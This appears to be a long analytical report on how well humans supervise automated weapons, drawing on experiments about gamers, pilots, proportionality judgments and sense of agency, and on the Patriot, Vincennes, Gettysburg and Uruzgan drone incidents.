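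In 2008 pilots with experience in manned combat aircraft flew the US Air Force's Predator drones, and researchers expected a shortage of such pilots soon. In a 2011 study, McKinley, McIntire and Funke of the Air Force Research Laboratory examined video-game players as possible substitutes. They gave 30 people (experienced pilots, experienced gamers and a control group) computer tasks that resembled parts of a drone operator's work. The pilots were best at handling several tasks at once, while the gamers were best at finding, identifying and tracking targets. Pilots and gamers landed a simulated drone about equally well, and both did better than the control group.

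Pilots may lose part of their advantage at a ground console, because they learn to fly partly from the sound and movement of the aircraft, and little of that reaches them there. Gamers are used to having only a screen. But people who spot things quickly may also be more likely to take up video games, so the result doesn't prove that gaming improved their skills. With 30 people in three groups, chance could also explain some of the differences.

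A British experiment tested judgment as well as control. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions*, had 60 gamers, private pilots and professional pilots make 21 decisions at three levels of danger during a simulated civilian cargo flight. The professional pilots and the gamers were the most confident. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the gamers were less overconfident overall, and their confidence consistently tracked their accuracy at every level of danger. This is useful in a supervisor, who has to know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

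All the groups, including professional pilots, were more confident in decisions that the aircraft's system controlled than in those where they intervened themselves. This is reasonable if the system is usually right, but it could make an operator slow to intervene when the system is wrong.

Smithsonian magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?* reported that the Air Force no longer requires its drone pilots to train first on fighters or other conventional aircraft. The experiments give that decision some support, but only for aircraft handling. None of the tasks required participants to decide whether a person or vehicle was a lawful target, and someone who can keep a camera on a moving truck may still not know that the intelligence on it is out of date.

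### Holding fire

A supervisor also has to be able to stop an action already under way. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff studied this ability, which psychologists call response inhibition, in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (2015). According to Labroots, 88 young adults played a Nintendo Wii game in which they had to shoot armed people and spare civilians. The players who shot the most civilians had more trouble paying attention and stopping an action once they had begun it. They were not the ones who acted on impulse.

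The Association for Psychological Science's *Itchy Trigger Finger?* reports that some of the volunteers then practiced response inhibition in three one-hour sessions, while others practiced searching for objects in pictures. Afterwards, the first group shot fewer civilians, while the second showed no change. Because both groups trained, the first is unlikely to have improved merely because it expected to. The study therefore shows that three hours of training had an effect on people who had never been soldiers.

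When Duke Today (2015) described the study, researchers did not yet know how long the effect lasted. In *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues objected that this line of research had relied on untrained people, simulated weapons or both, and they studied the question in live-fire exercises.

Shooting in the game is also only partly like supervising a weapon. The player starts the shot and has to hold it back, like an operator in the loop who has approved two hundred launchers in a row and is about to approve the next. An operator on the loop has to act to stop the machine from firing, so practice at holding back would not help. A trial of this training on supervisors would also have to count their false vetoes.

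### How many civilians an attack may cost

Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would consider excessive harm to civilians, which assumes that commanders roughly agree. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) tested this assumption on 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 other Americans.

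Participants read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The researchers told them that no less harmful method would achieve the same military result. Those who considered the target legitimate could then answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilian would die, that it was permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, that it was permissible up to a number of deaths they had to name, or that they could not give a reasoned answer. Since both targets had real military value, someone who understood the principle of proportionality would normally name a number.

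Most of the academics and officers who answered did so. The laypeople's answers were split fairly evenly among no deaths, almost any number and a specific limit. The table gives the limits people named, with the range that contained the middle half of the answers.

| | Academics | Officers | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the headquarters a legitimate target | 91.1% | 97.4% | 73.9% |
| Headquarters: median limit on civilian deaths | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
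| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Air base: median limit on civilian deaths | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

The typical layperson who named a limit gave almost the same one as the typical officer. The officers disagreed widely with one another. For the headquarters, the middle half of their answers spanned more than three times the median, compared with less than twice the median for laypeople. A few people in every group gave very large numbers, which raised the officers' average to 11,448.

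The officers did have some advantages. About a quarter of the laypeople did not accept an enemy headquarters as a target, so as supervisors they might veto lawful attacks. On average, officers and academics allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, as the law implies they should, but the laypeople did not reliably do so.

The officers also seemed harder to sway. Some participants first had to say whether the attack would be permissible if it killed 30 civilians. This figure affected the limits that academics and laypeople later set, but Statman and colleagues found no such effect among the officers. If these findings hold up, software that displays a forecast of civilian deaths could change how many deaths a user considers acceptable, as well as how many they expect.

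About 62 percent of the officers had combat experience, and their answers did not differ notably from those of officers without it. This comparison comes closer than most studies to isolating the effect of combat experience, since both groups were officers in the same two armies, with an average of 17 years of service. But only 99 officers named a limit for each target, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

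Nationality made a clearer difference. Israeli officers were less tolerant of civilian deaths than American officers, as the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* also emphasizes, although both learn the same legal rule. American officers also agreed with one another less, and their limits for the headquarters spread over more than five times the median. What an army teaches may therefore matter more here than whether an officer has fought, though national culture and the wars each army has in mind could also explain the gap. (The survey predates the war in Gaza that began in 2023.)

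The study measures agreement and consistency, not accuracy, because nobody can check which number is right. It gave officers far less information than a real targeting file would. In a response published with the study, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes some of the disagreement to different estimates of what each attack would achieve, and some to conflicting moral intuitions. A better file could bring the estimates closer together but probably wouldn't resolve the moral disagreement.

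Another law professor, Amichai Cohen, argues in the same volume that the principle protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, warn people where they can, and investigate afterwards. As far as urgency permits, he would give the decision to whoever in the military knows most about how the attack will affect civilians. This standard favors targeting knowledge, so at the garage it might favor the analyst who knows who lives on the street over an infantry officer who has served three tours.

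### Feeling responsible

A person can know that an attack is wrong and still let it happen because the decision doesn't feel like theirs. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) tested whether military life changes people's feeling that a decision is their own. Pairs of volunteers in Belgium took turns at a keyboard, where they could press "SHOCK", which gave the other person a painful electric shock and earned money, or "NO SHOCK". In some rounds the volunteer chose freely, and in others an experimenter gave the order.

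People may give answers that flatter themselves when asked how responsible they feel, so the researchers used an indirect measure. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the volunteers estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they have acted voluntarily, and psychologists take this as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action oneself. To compare people, the researchers converted each estimate into standard deviations above or below that person's average.

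The first experiment compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets. The civilians perceived shorter delays when they chose freely (-0.17) than when they obeyed (0.11). The cadets showed no significant difference, because their sense of agency was already weaker when they chose freely (-0.03). It made no difference whether an officer in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

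The second experiment compared 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets who had trained for about five years and become lieutenants. The privates resembled the junior cadets, although they had served about as long as the senior cadets. The senior cadets were more like civilians, with a strong sense of agency when they were free to choose (-0.13). Their brains responded strongly to the tone even when they followed orders, while the privates' brains responded weakly in both conditions.

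Caspar and colleagues found that junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, so dropout doesn't seem to explain why lieutenants had a stronger one. Uniforms don't seem to explain the pattern either, since volunteers in *Does the cowl make the monk?* had a stronger sense of agency in a military uniform than in their own clothes. The most likely cause is officer training or the rank that comes with it, but the experiment can't separate the two because the lieutenants had both. The lieutenants also had master's degrees, while the army requires only an elementary school certificate of its privates. The experiment also didn't follow the same people over time.

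Length of service alone evidently didn't restore the privates' sense of agency. If this carries over to targeting, junior soldiers who are assigned to approve strikes and trained mainly to keep up with the queue might barely feel that they are deciding. Training that stresses accountability might help, and nothing in the results suggests it has to involve combat. But a stronger sense of agency might not lead to better decisions. Hardly anyone disobeyed an order in these experiments, so the results don't show whether the people who felt most responsible would have been the most likely to refuse.

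### What combat does to restraint

Surveys of American troops in Iraq provide some evidence about combat itself. In 2006 an Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and about 10 percent reported hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Harben (2007) reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that soldiers with high levels of combat were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants as those with low levels, as were soldiers with high levels of anger compared with calmer ones. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

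A soldier who sees more combat also meets more civilians and so has more chances to mistreat them. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) surveyed 421 randomly selected soldiers from an infantry brigade in Iraq. They tried to account for this contact by controlling for how much time each soldier spent outside the base. They also controlled for age, sex, rank, education, earlier deployments, depression and post-traumatic stress. Combat exposure was the only factor that still significantly predicted mistreatment.

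Each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure was associated with about 7 percent higher odds of mistreatment. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base averaged 19.1 points, and the others averaged 8.2. That 10.9-point difference corresponds to roughly double the odds (1.07^10.9 ≈ 2.1). This estimate is based on only 28 soldiers who admitted to mistreating someone, and combat may not have caused all of the difference in odds.

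Earlier combat deployments did not significantly predict more or less mistreatment, which seemed to be associated with fighting in recent months. "Combat experience" covers both a veteran who has been home for five years and a soldier who lost a friend last week, though the two may be very different.

The brigade had also gone through training meant to improve its conduct. Over 60 to 90 minutes, officers and sergeants showed their own subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what the soldiers in them should have done. Warner and colleagues compared a survey of 397 soldiers taken before the training with the survey of 421 taken three to four months after it.

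| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Met an ethical situation and did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

Chance could explain the fall in hitting and kicking, but it probably doesn't explain the other changes. The second group had seen more combat than the first, so the earlier findings suggested that it would behave worse. The recent paper *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* calls the study a notable exception in a field where researchers have rarely tested whether training with scenarios improves ethical decisions.

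Still, the whole brigade took the training, so there was no untrained comparison group. Soldiers whose leaders had condemned such behavior may also have become less willing to admit it, although the survey was anonymous and came months after the training. The U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) found that unethical behavior declined in the last four months of a deployment, although Warner and colleagues argue that conduct normally gets worse as a deployment goes on. The second survey came roughly ten to twelve months into a fifteen-month deployment, so it may have caught the start of such a decline. The training probably did some good, though perhaps less than the table suggests.

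The surveys covered soldiers on patrol, who may be angry about an ambush in a way that an analyst in an office is not. Kicking a prisoner is also a different failing from approving a strike on the wrong truck. The surveys measured restraint rather than perception, and combat could make someone quicker to recognize a rocket crew but less concerned about the family next door. Still, the surveys are evidence against the idea that combat alone teaches people to use force carefully.

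### Veterans and trained non-veterans

None of these studies compares how combat veterans and equally trained people without combat experience supervise an autonomous weapon. Statman and colleagues compared officers with and without combat experience, but on a questionnaire about civilian deaths. The 1993 study that found the same biases in seasoned naval officers and trainees measured tactical experience, which an officer can gain without fighting in a battle.

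Such a comparison would not have to be very large. If veterans catch 70 percent of wrong targets and non-veterans catch 60 percent, each group would have to judge about 350 wrong targets to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a group of 36 people who each review 100 proposals would judge 360 wrong targets. Each group would need to be somewhat larger in practice, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. At 86 seconds per target, each session would last about two hours and twenty minutes.

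The veterans and non-veterans would need the same rank, the same targeting course and the same time on the software. Researchers could then give a random half of each group an extra week of training on how the weapon fails, and measure how much it improves each group's performance. If non-veterans with the extra week did as well as veterans without it, an army could accept the training in place of combat experience, at least for that weapon and that kind of target.

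Researchers can't assign people to combat at random, and veterans who are still serving are those who survived, stayed healthy and chose to remain. Researchers can partly address this by testing the same soldiers before and after a deployment and giving the same tests to a similar unit that stays home. If the deployed soldiers improve more, combat is a plausible reason, but months of reading real intelligence files could also explain the difference.

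## Air-defence crews: what happened with Patriot and Aegis

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves, so theirs is the longest record of people doing this job with live missiles. Serious accidents have been too rare and too different from one another to show whether combat veterans make better supervisors. But inquiries into them did establish, sometimes minute by minute, what the crew saw, what they knew about the weapon and what they did.

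The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley looks back on more than 35 years of work with it. Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and was an air-defense officer in the early 1970s.

### A mode borrowed from another weapon

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar picks up, but it can't fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley's main complaint is that once a crew turns on automatic mode, they have few ways to influence how the computer conducts an engagement.

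One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

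The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view of automatic operation. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot didn't shoot any down, and the Army was very pleased with it. Over the next decade, the Army staffed the crews with less experienced people and trained them less. By 2002, its guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

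In 1992, Hawley wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* to warn the Army about relying on the automatic mode. He "got nowhere" with the people who developed the system and its training. Twelve years later, a member of the team investigating Patriot's accidents told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published the paper in 2005.

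The Gulf War had also shown how much can depend on knowing a machine's faults. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a timing error in Patriot's software that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Because of it, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Specialists had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A crew that knew about the error could presumably have restarted the computer, but combat training would not have taught them to do so.

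### The Tornado

On March 23, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot radar picked up a British Tornado. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, worked badly. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defense. According to the British inquiry, which Ding quotes, the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

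A person probably approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, which would mean they died even though a human was in the loop. The CSET report notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement. This can hardly refer to the other fatal shootdown, in which Patriot was in automatic mode, so it probably refers to the Tornado.

Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training. The crew therefore lacked knowledge that the Army already had and that an instructor could have taught any soldier or civilian in an afternoon.

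Knowing about the error would have given the crew a reason to doubt the label, but they would still have had to work out what the object was. That takes air-battle judgment, the air-defense form of targeting knowledge. Operators need to know which friendly aircraft are in the area and how aircraft and missiles each look on a radar display. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have had enough time or information to overrule the software. The crew had a minute, so it's hard to be sure whether more experience would have helped. But the Army had not encouraged crews to try. The CSET report quotes a description of their habits: "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

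### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired at anything, so they told the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

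About a week later the computers reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into a false "ghost track". The battalion headquarters coordinated several batteries, and its tactical director, the officer in charge of the air battle, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode and the computers had already classified the track as a threat, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

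The missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been and switched on its seeker. It detected a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby and killed the pilot.

The tactical director needed to know one fact, that "ready" meant "fire" when the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley isn't sure whether the director had never learned this or forgot it under pressure. The difference matters for training, because a lecture could have taught the fact, but remembering it during an attack would have required repeated practice or a display that made the danger obvious. The standby order was a sensible precaution, but it created a new hazard because, by adding a human check, commanders had turned a routine order into a command to shoot.

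An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18, and he thinks both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the war, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive before crews could get that permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the purpose of the standby order without that order's hidden risk.

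American Patriots made 11 engagements in the war, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. (Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements because he includes the F-16.) With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The figures also don't measure how good the crews were at catching mistakes, since they exclude tracks that operators correctly declined to shoot at.

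### What a good crew would need

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defense, Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months interviewing people and watching crews train. He described the results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

The Army's own board had already criticized Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of critical thinking, and had called the weapon too lethal for crews with so little training. Hawley agreed, and deliberately wrote of "expertise" rather than training. A crew that has only learned procedures can run through them quickly, but is as brittle as the software when something unusual happens. An expert can recognize when a developing situation doesn't fit the procedure, and work out what to do from a broad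 knowledge of the weapon and of air combat.

According to Hawley, just becoming a competent journeyman takes several years of full-time work. At about 2,000 working hours a year, that is many thousands of hours. Few soldiers get that much experience, because the Army's personnel system moves them to new jobs before they become good at their old ones. Units were also losing people to two wars. Crews who arrived at an advanced training center often needed remedial lessons before they could use it.

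Hawley's team tested a different course with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. It relied on deliberate practice, in which trainees work through hard cases under expert instructors. Hawley reports good results but gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much the soldiers improved. The Army then made the extra training equipment available to units but did little about the teaching method, which his team thought more important. The Pentagon's director of testing concluded from a later operational test that operating Patriot took more expertise than Army training standards provided.

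The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including the displays, the software and the way the Army preferred to operate the system. It also found that the IFF problem had appeared in exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended "more operator involvement and control in the functioning of a Patriot battery".

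More involvement helps only if operators know enough to use it. Hawley learned over his career that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", because the crew has the authority to stop a shot but lacks the knowledge to judge when it should. He thinks the Pentagon's old requirement of "positive human control" had little effect because developers could satisfy it merely by putting "a warm body" at the controls.

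By 2017 he had become more pessimistic. He was "no longer sure" what adequate training for this job would mean, and thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Like Bainbridge, he doubted that people could stay alert when little happens or take over at short notice. By then the Army had added cases like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Yet crews in operational tests still made the same sort of mistake, particularly when events departed from the script.

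This is the judgment of someone who knew the weapon unusually well, but it isn't a measurement. The crews who kept making mistakes had not had the years of practice that Hawley recommends, so their failures don't show that experts would fail too. He kept asking for longer and harder training, in which crews would learn from experience when to trust the machine and when to look more closely. He seems to think training would prevent some accidents but wouldn't make supervision dependable. He also accepts near-autonomous operation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who checked each one would be overwhelmed.

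### The airliner that was climbing

Patriot crews in 2003 accepted incorrect information from their system, whereas the crew of the USS Vincennes made their mistake in 1988 even though the ship's Aegis system had recorded the correct data.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz. The ship had Aegis, a combat system then new, which tracks aircraft and can control the ship's missiles. Iran Air flight 655, a passenger flight, appeared on the radar. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward them. About four minutes after it appeared, the captain decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

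The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing. The CSET report also says that Aegis identified it as civilian, but Ding mentions only the accurate data. Investigators attributed the error to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack overlook or reinterpret information that doesn't fit. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

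Later studies put more of the blame on the displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads or on paper during a battle. Some of the crew may have mistaken the airliner's shrinking range for its altitude.

Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed another possible sequence of events, in which the crew received information about the wrong plane. Aegis had given the airliner the track number 4474. A nearby American ship, the USS Sides, was tracking it as 4131, and Aegis may have switched to that number automatically. The number 4474 then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When somebody on the Vincennes asked about 4474, the answer would have been that it was descending, because the number now referred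 to the Navy aircraft.

If Dotterway is right, the crew also needed to know that a track number could change without warning. An officer who knew this could have asked for the aircraft's position as well as its number. If the crew misread the range, they needed more practice with the display. Some of them were evidently uncomfortable with the equipment. Ding cites a *Newsweek* investigation that reported that one senior tactical officer disliked computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. It is harder to say what training would have prevented scenario fulfillment, because training does little to reduce bias.

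### Two services, similar machines

The CSET report compares how the Army supervises Patriot with how the Navy supervises Aegis. The two systems give their crews much the same choices. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on.

| What the crew does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Lets software identify tracks | Automatic identification mode | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines |
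| Fires by hand at threats the software has picked out | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Can halt engagements that the software starts | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

CSET attributes the difference to how each service trained people to use these choices. The Army relied more on the machine, while the Navy relied more on its sailors. Several sailors help identify a track even when the software could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and urges officers to have other aircraft look at an unidentified contact.

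The comparison is useful but rests on little evidence. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from the accident rather than what the ship's crew had been taught. A handful of accidents also can't show which approach is safer, particularly when we don't know how often each service's crews faced a difficult decision.

Supervisors need more than skepticism toward the machine. A crew that distrusts a correct display can kill as many people as one that trusts a wrong one, and the Vincennes crew killed nearly a hundred times as many people as Patriot missiles did in 2003. Crews also need to know what to do when they doubt the equipment. The same Navy manual states that if time is short and the contact hasn't given the correct IFF response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An officer who knows that the equipment fails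 could still shoot down a friendly aircraft by following this rule.

### The Gettysburg

A month after CSET published its comparison, a Navy crew relied too much on its equipment and shot down a Navy jet. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea. The group had just carried out its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who answered sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. At about two in the morning on December 22, 2024, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s coming in to land on the Truman.

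The Navy published its heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstruct the events from it. The ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both failed repeatedly during the deployment. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes. Its captain was surprised to learn that some of the returning jets had been reassigned to hunt drones, and he called his superiors to object. Later, people on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

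The watch in the ship's combat information center changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know the IFF was faulty. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown, although other data should have shown they were friendly. The crew then mistook them for cruise missiles. The ship's first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea. The ship had also targeted a third aircraft but didn't fire on it.

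On the Truman's side, the strike group's lawyer was the first to notice that something was badly wrong, when he or she saw friendly markings on what was supposed to be a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Recognizing the mistake didn't take a background in combat, but someone with the authority to act still had to respond to it. This single observation proves little about who makes a good supervisor, and by then the display may have been clearer than the one the Gettysburg's operators had.

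Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had low situation awareness and his team couldn't help him restore it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that people up and down the chain of command missed warning signs, kept quiet about their concerns or relied too heavily on the ship's data. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes too little training together, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg, and poor cohesion in the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the other ships.

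The operators may have understood very well how IFF works in general, but no course could have told them that it wasn't working that night. They needed to hear that from the previous watch. They also lacked a good picture of the air battle, and more practice with the Truman's pilots would probably have helped. A team used to how the jets return might have questioned whether two contacts flying the approach to the carrier were cruise missiles.

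### Crews or designers

Ding thinks investigators look for causes too late in a system's history. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times and the crew's level of experience nearly 20 times, but never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis. In a study of military aviation accidents that Ding cites, 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety came at the concept stage, years before any crew used the equipment.

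He attributes the trouble to the "waterfall" method of developing software. The armed forces write down their requirements, the contractor builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when it costs too much to change. A former RCA engineer recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could change its settings by landing on it. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. ARI similarly concludes that brittleness and opacity in newer weapons are design problems, and that the conditions for overseeing a weapon are largely fixed by the time it reaches its operators.

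The Gettysburg case supports part of this. The faults in how Aegis handled IFF turned out to affect ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the system's software. But more than 30 Navy warships had fought in the region, and a fault that so many ships shared can't by itself explain why this crew fired on friendly jets. The weeks apart and the poor handover must have mattered too.

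Ding's evidence that better development prevents accidents is also thin. His positive example is the software that the Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its programmers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. That is impressive, but the evacuation lasted only 17 days, and the software never had to distinguish friends from enemies.

Hawley, whom Ding quotes at length, sees design and training as complementary. He blames decisions that engineers, testers and commanders made years before 2003, but he also wants much better crews. When his team helped improve Patriot's controls, every change altered how crews used the weapon and so required new training. ARI also seems too pessimistic about weapons already in service. Engineers added Weapon Safe some twenty years after the first Patriots reached the Army, and it removed the hazard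 that had killed the F/A-18's pilot.

### What fighting contributed

The Patriot crews were fairly inexperienced, and the Vincennes crew had seldom used Aegis under pressure. They mostly lacked experience with the weapon, and Hawley's remedy is years of hard practice at the console rather than time in battle. The practice scenarios also have to be realistic. In tests of Aegis before 1988, crews could guess roughly when an attack would come and from which direction, which would have prepared them poorly for encountering an airliner during a gunfight.

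Fighting may even have made two of the accidents more likely. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with boats when the airliner took off. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Truman's group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, and its crews had reason to expect more. People who have just been attacked are quick to see another attack, which saves them when it is real. A veteran of many such attacks might have been calmer or might have fired sooner, and these accidents don't show which.

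Combat experience might have helped most in the design of Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with the forerunners of Aegis and knew what it was like to read their displays in action. He wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but his boss didn't give way. With that indicator, a sailor who had never been in a battle could have seen at a glance that flight 655 was climbing.

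## Drone crews: remote Predator teams and autonomous drones in Ukraine

Predator crews operated an armed surveillance drone, which the US Air Force retired in 2018, from another continent. They were safe and could watch a vehicle for hours, while an air-defense crew may have less than a minute to decide and may die if it waits. On February 21, 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for about three and a half hours and mistook the travelers for Taliban fighters. Army helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed up to 23 civilians.

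Major General Timothy McHale investigated the attack for the US command in Afghanistan, and the Pentagon released more than 2,000 pages of his file after a lawsuit. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of what the crew said to one another and over the radio. The geographer Derek Gregory used the whole file to reconstruct the night in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

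### Three vehicles before dawn

A dozen American Special Forces soldiers and their Afghan partners had landed near the village of Khod to search for insurgents. Their captain, as ground force commander, had to decide whether to order an airstrike. He first had to establish that the people in the vehicles were armed enemies and an imminent threat, but he couldn't see them. He relied on intercepted Taliban radio traffic, which suggested that fighters were gathering to attack him, and on what the Predator's pilot told the air controller at his side.

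The pilot sat at Creech Air Force Base with a camera operator and an intelligence coordinator. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages. The screeners couldn't speak to the soldiers in Khod, so the captain learned what they had noticed only if the crew passed it on.

The travelers were shopkeepers, students, people with medical appointments and families visiting relatives. They were driving together because they were afraid of the Taliban. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, condensed from David Cloud's reporting for the Los Angeles Times, the crew of an American gunship saw two of the drivers flash their headlights at 5:08 a.m. Six minutes later, the team in Khod radioed that the commander intended to destroy the vehicles and the people in them. He waited more than three hours for better evidence, but everyone involved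 had already heard what he expected to find.

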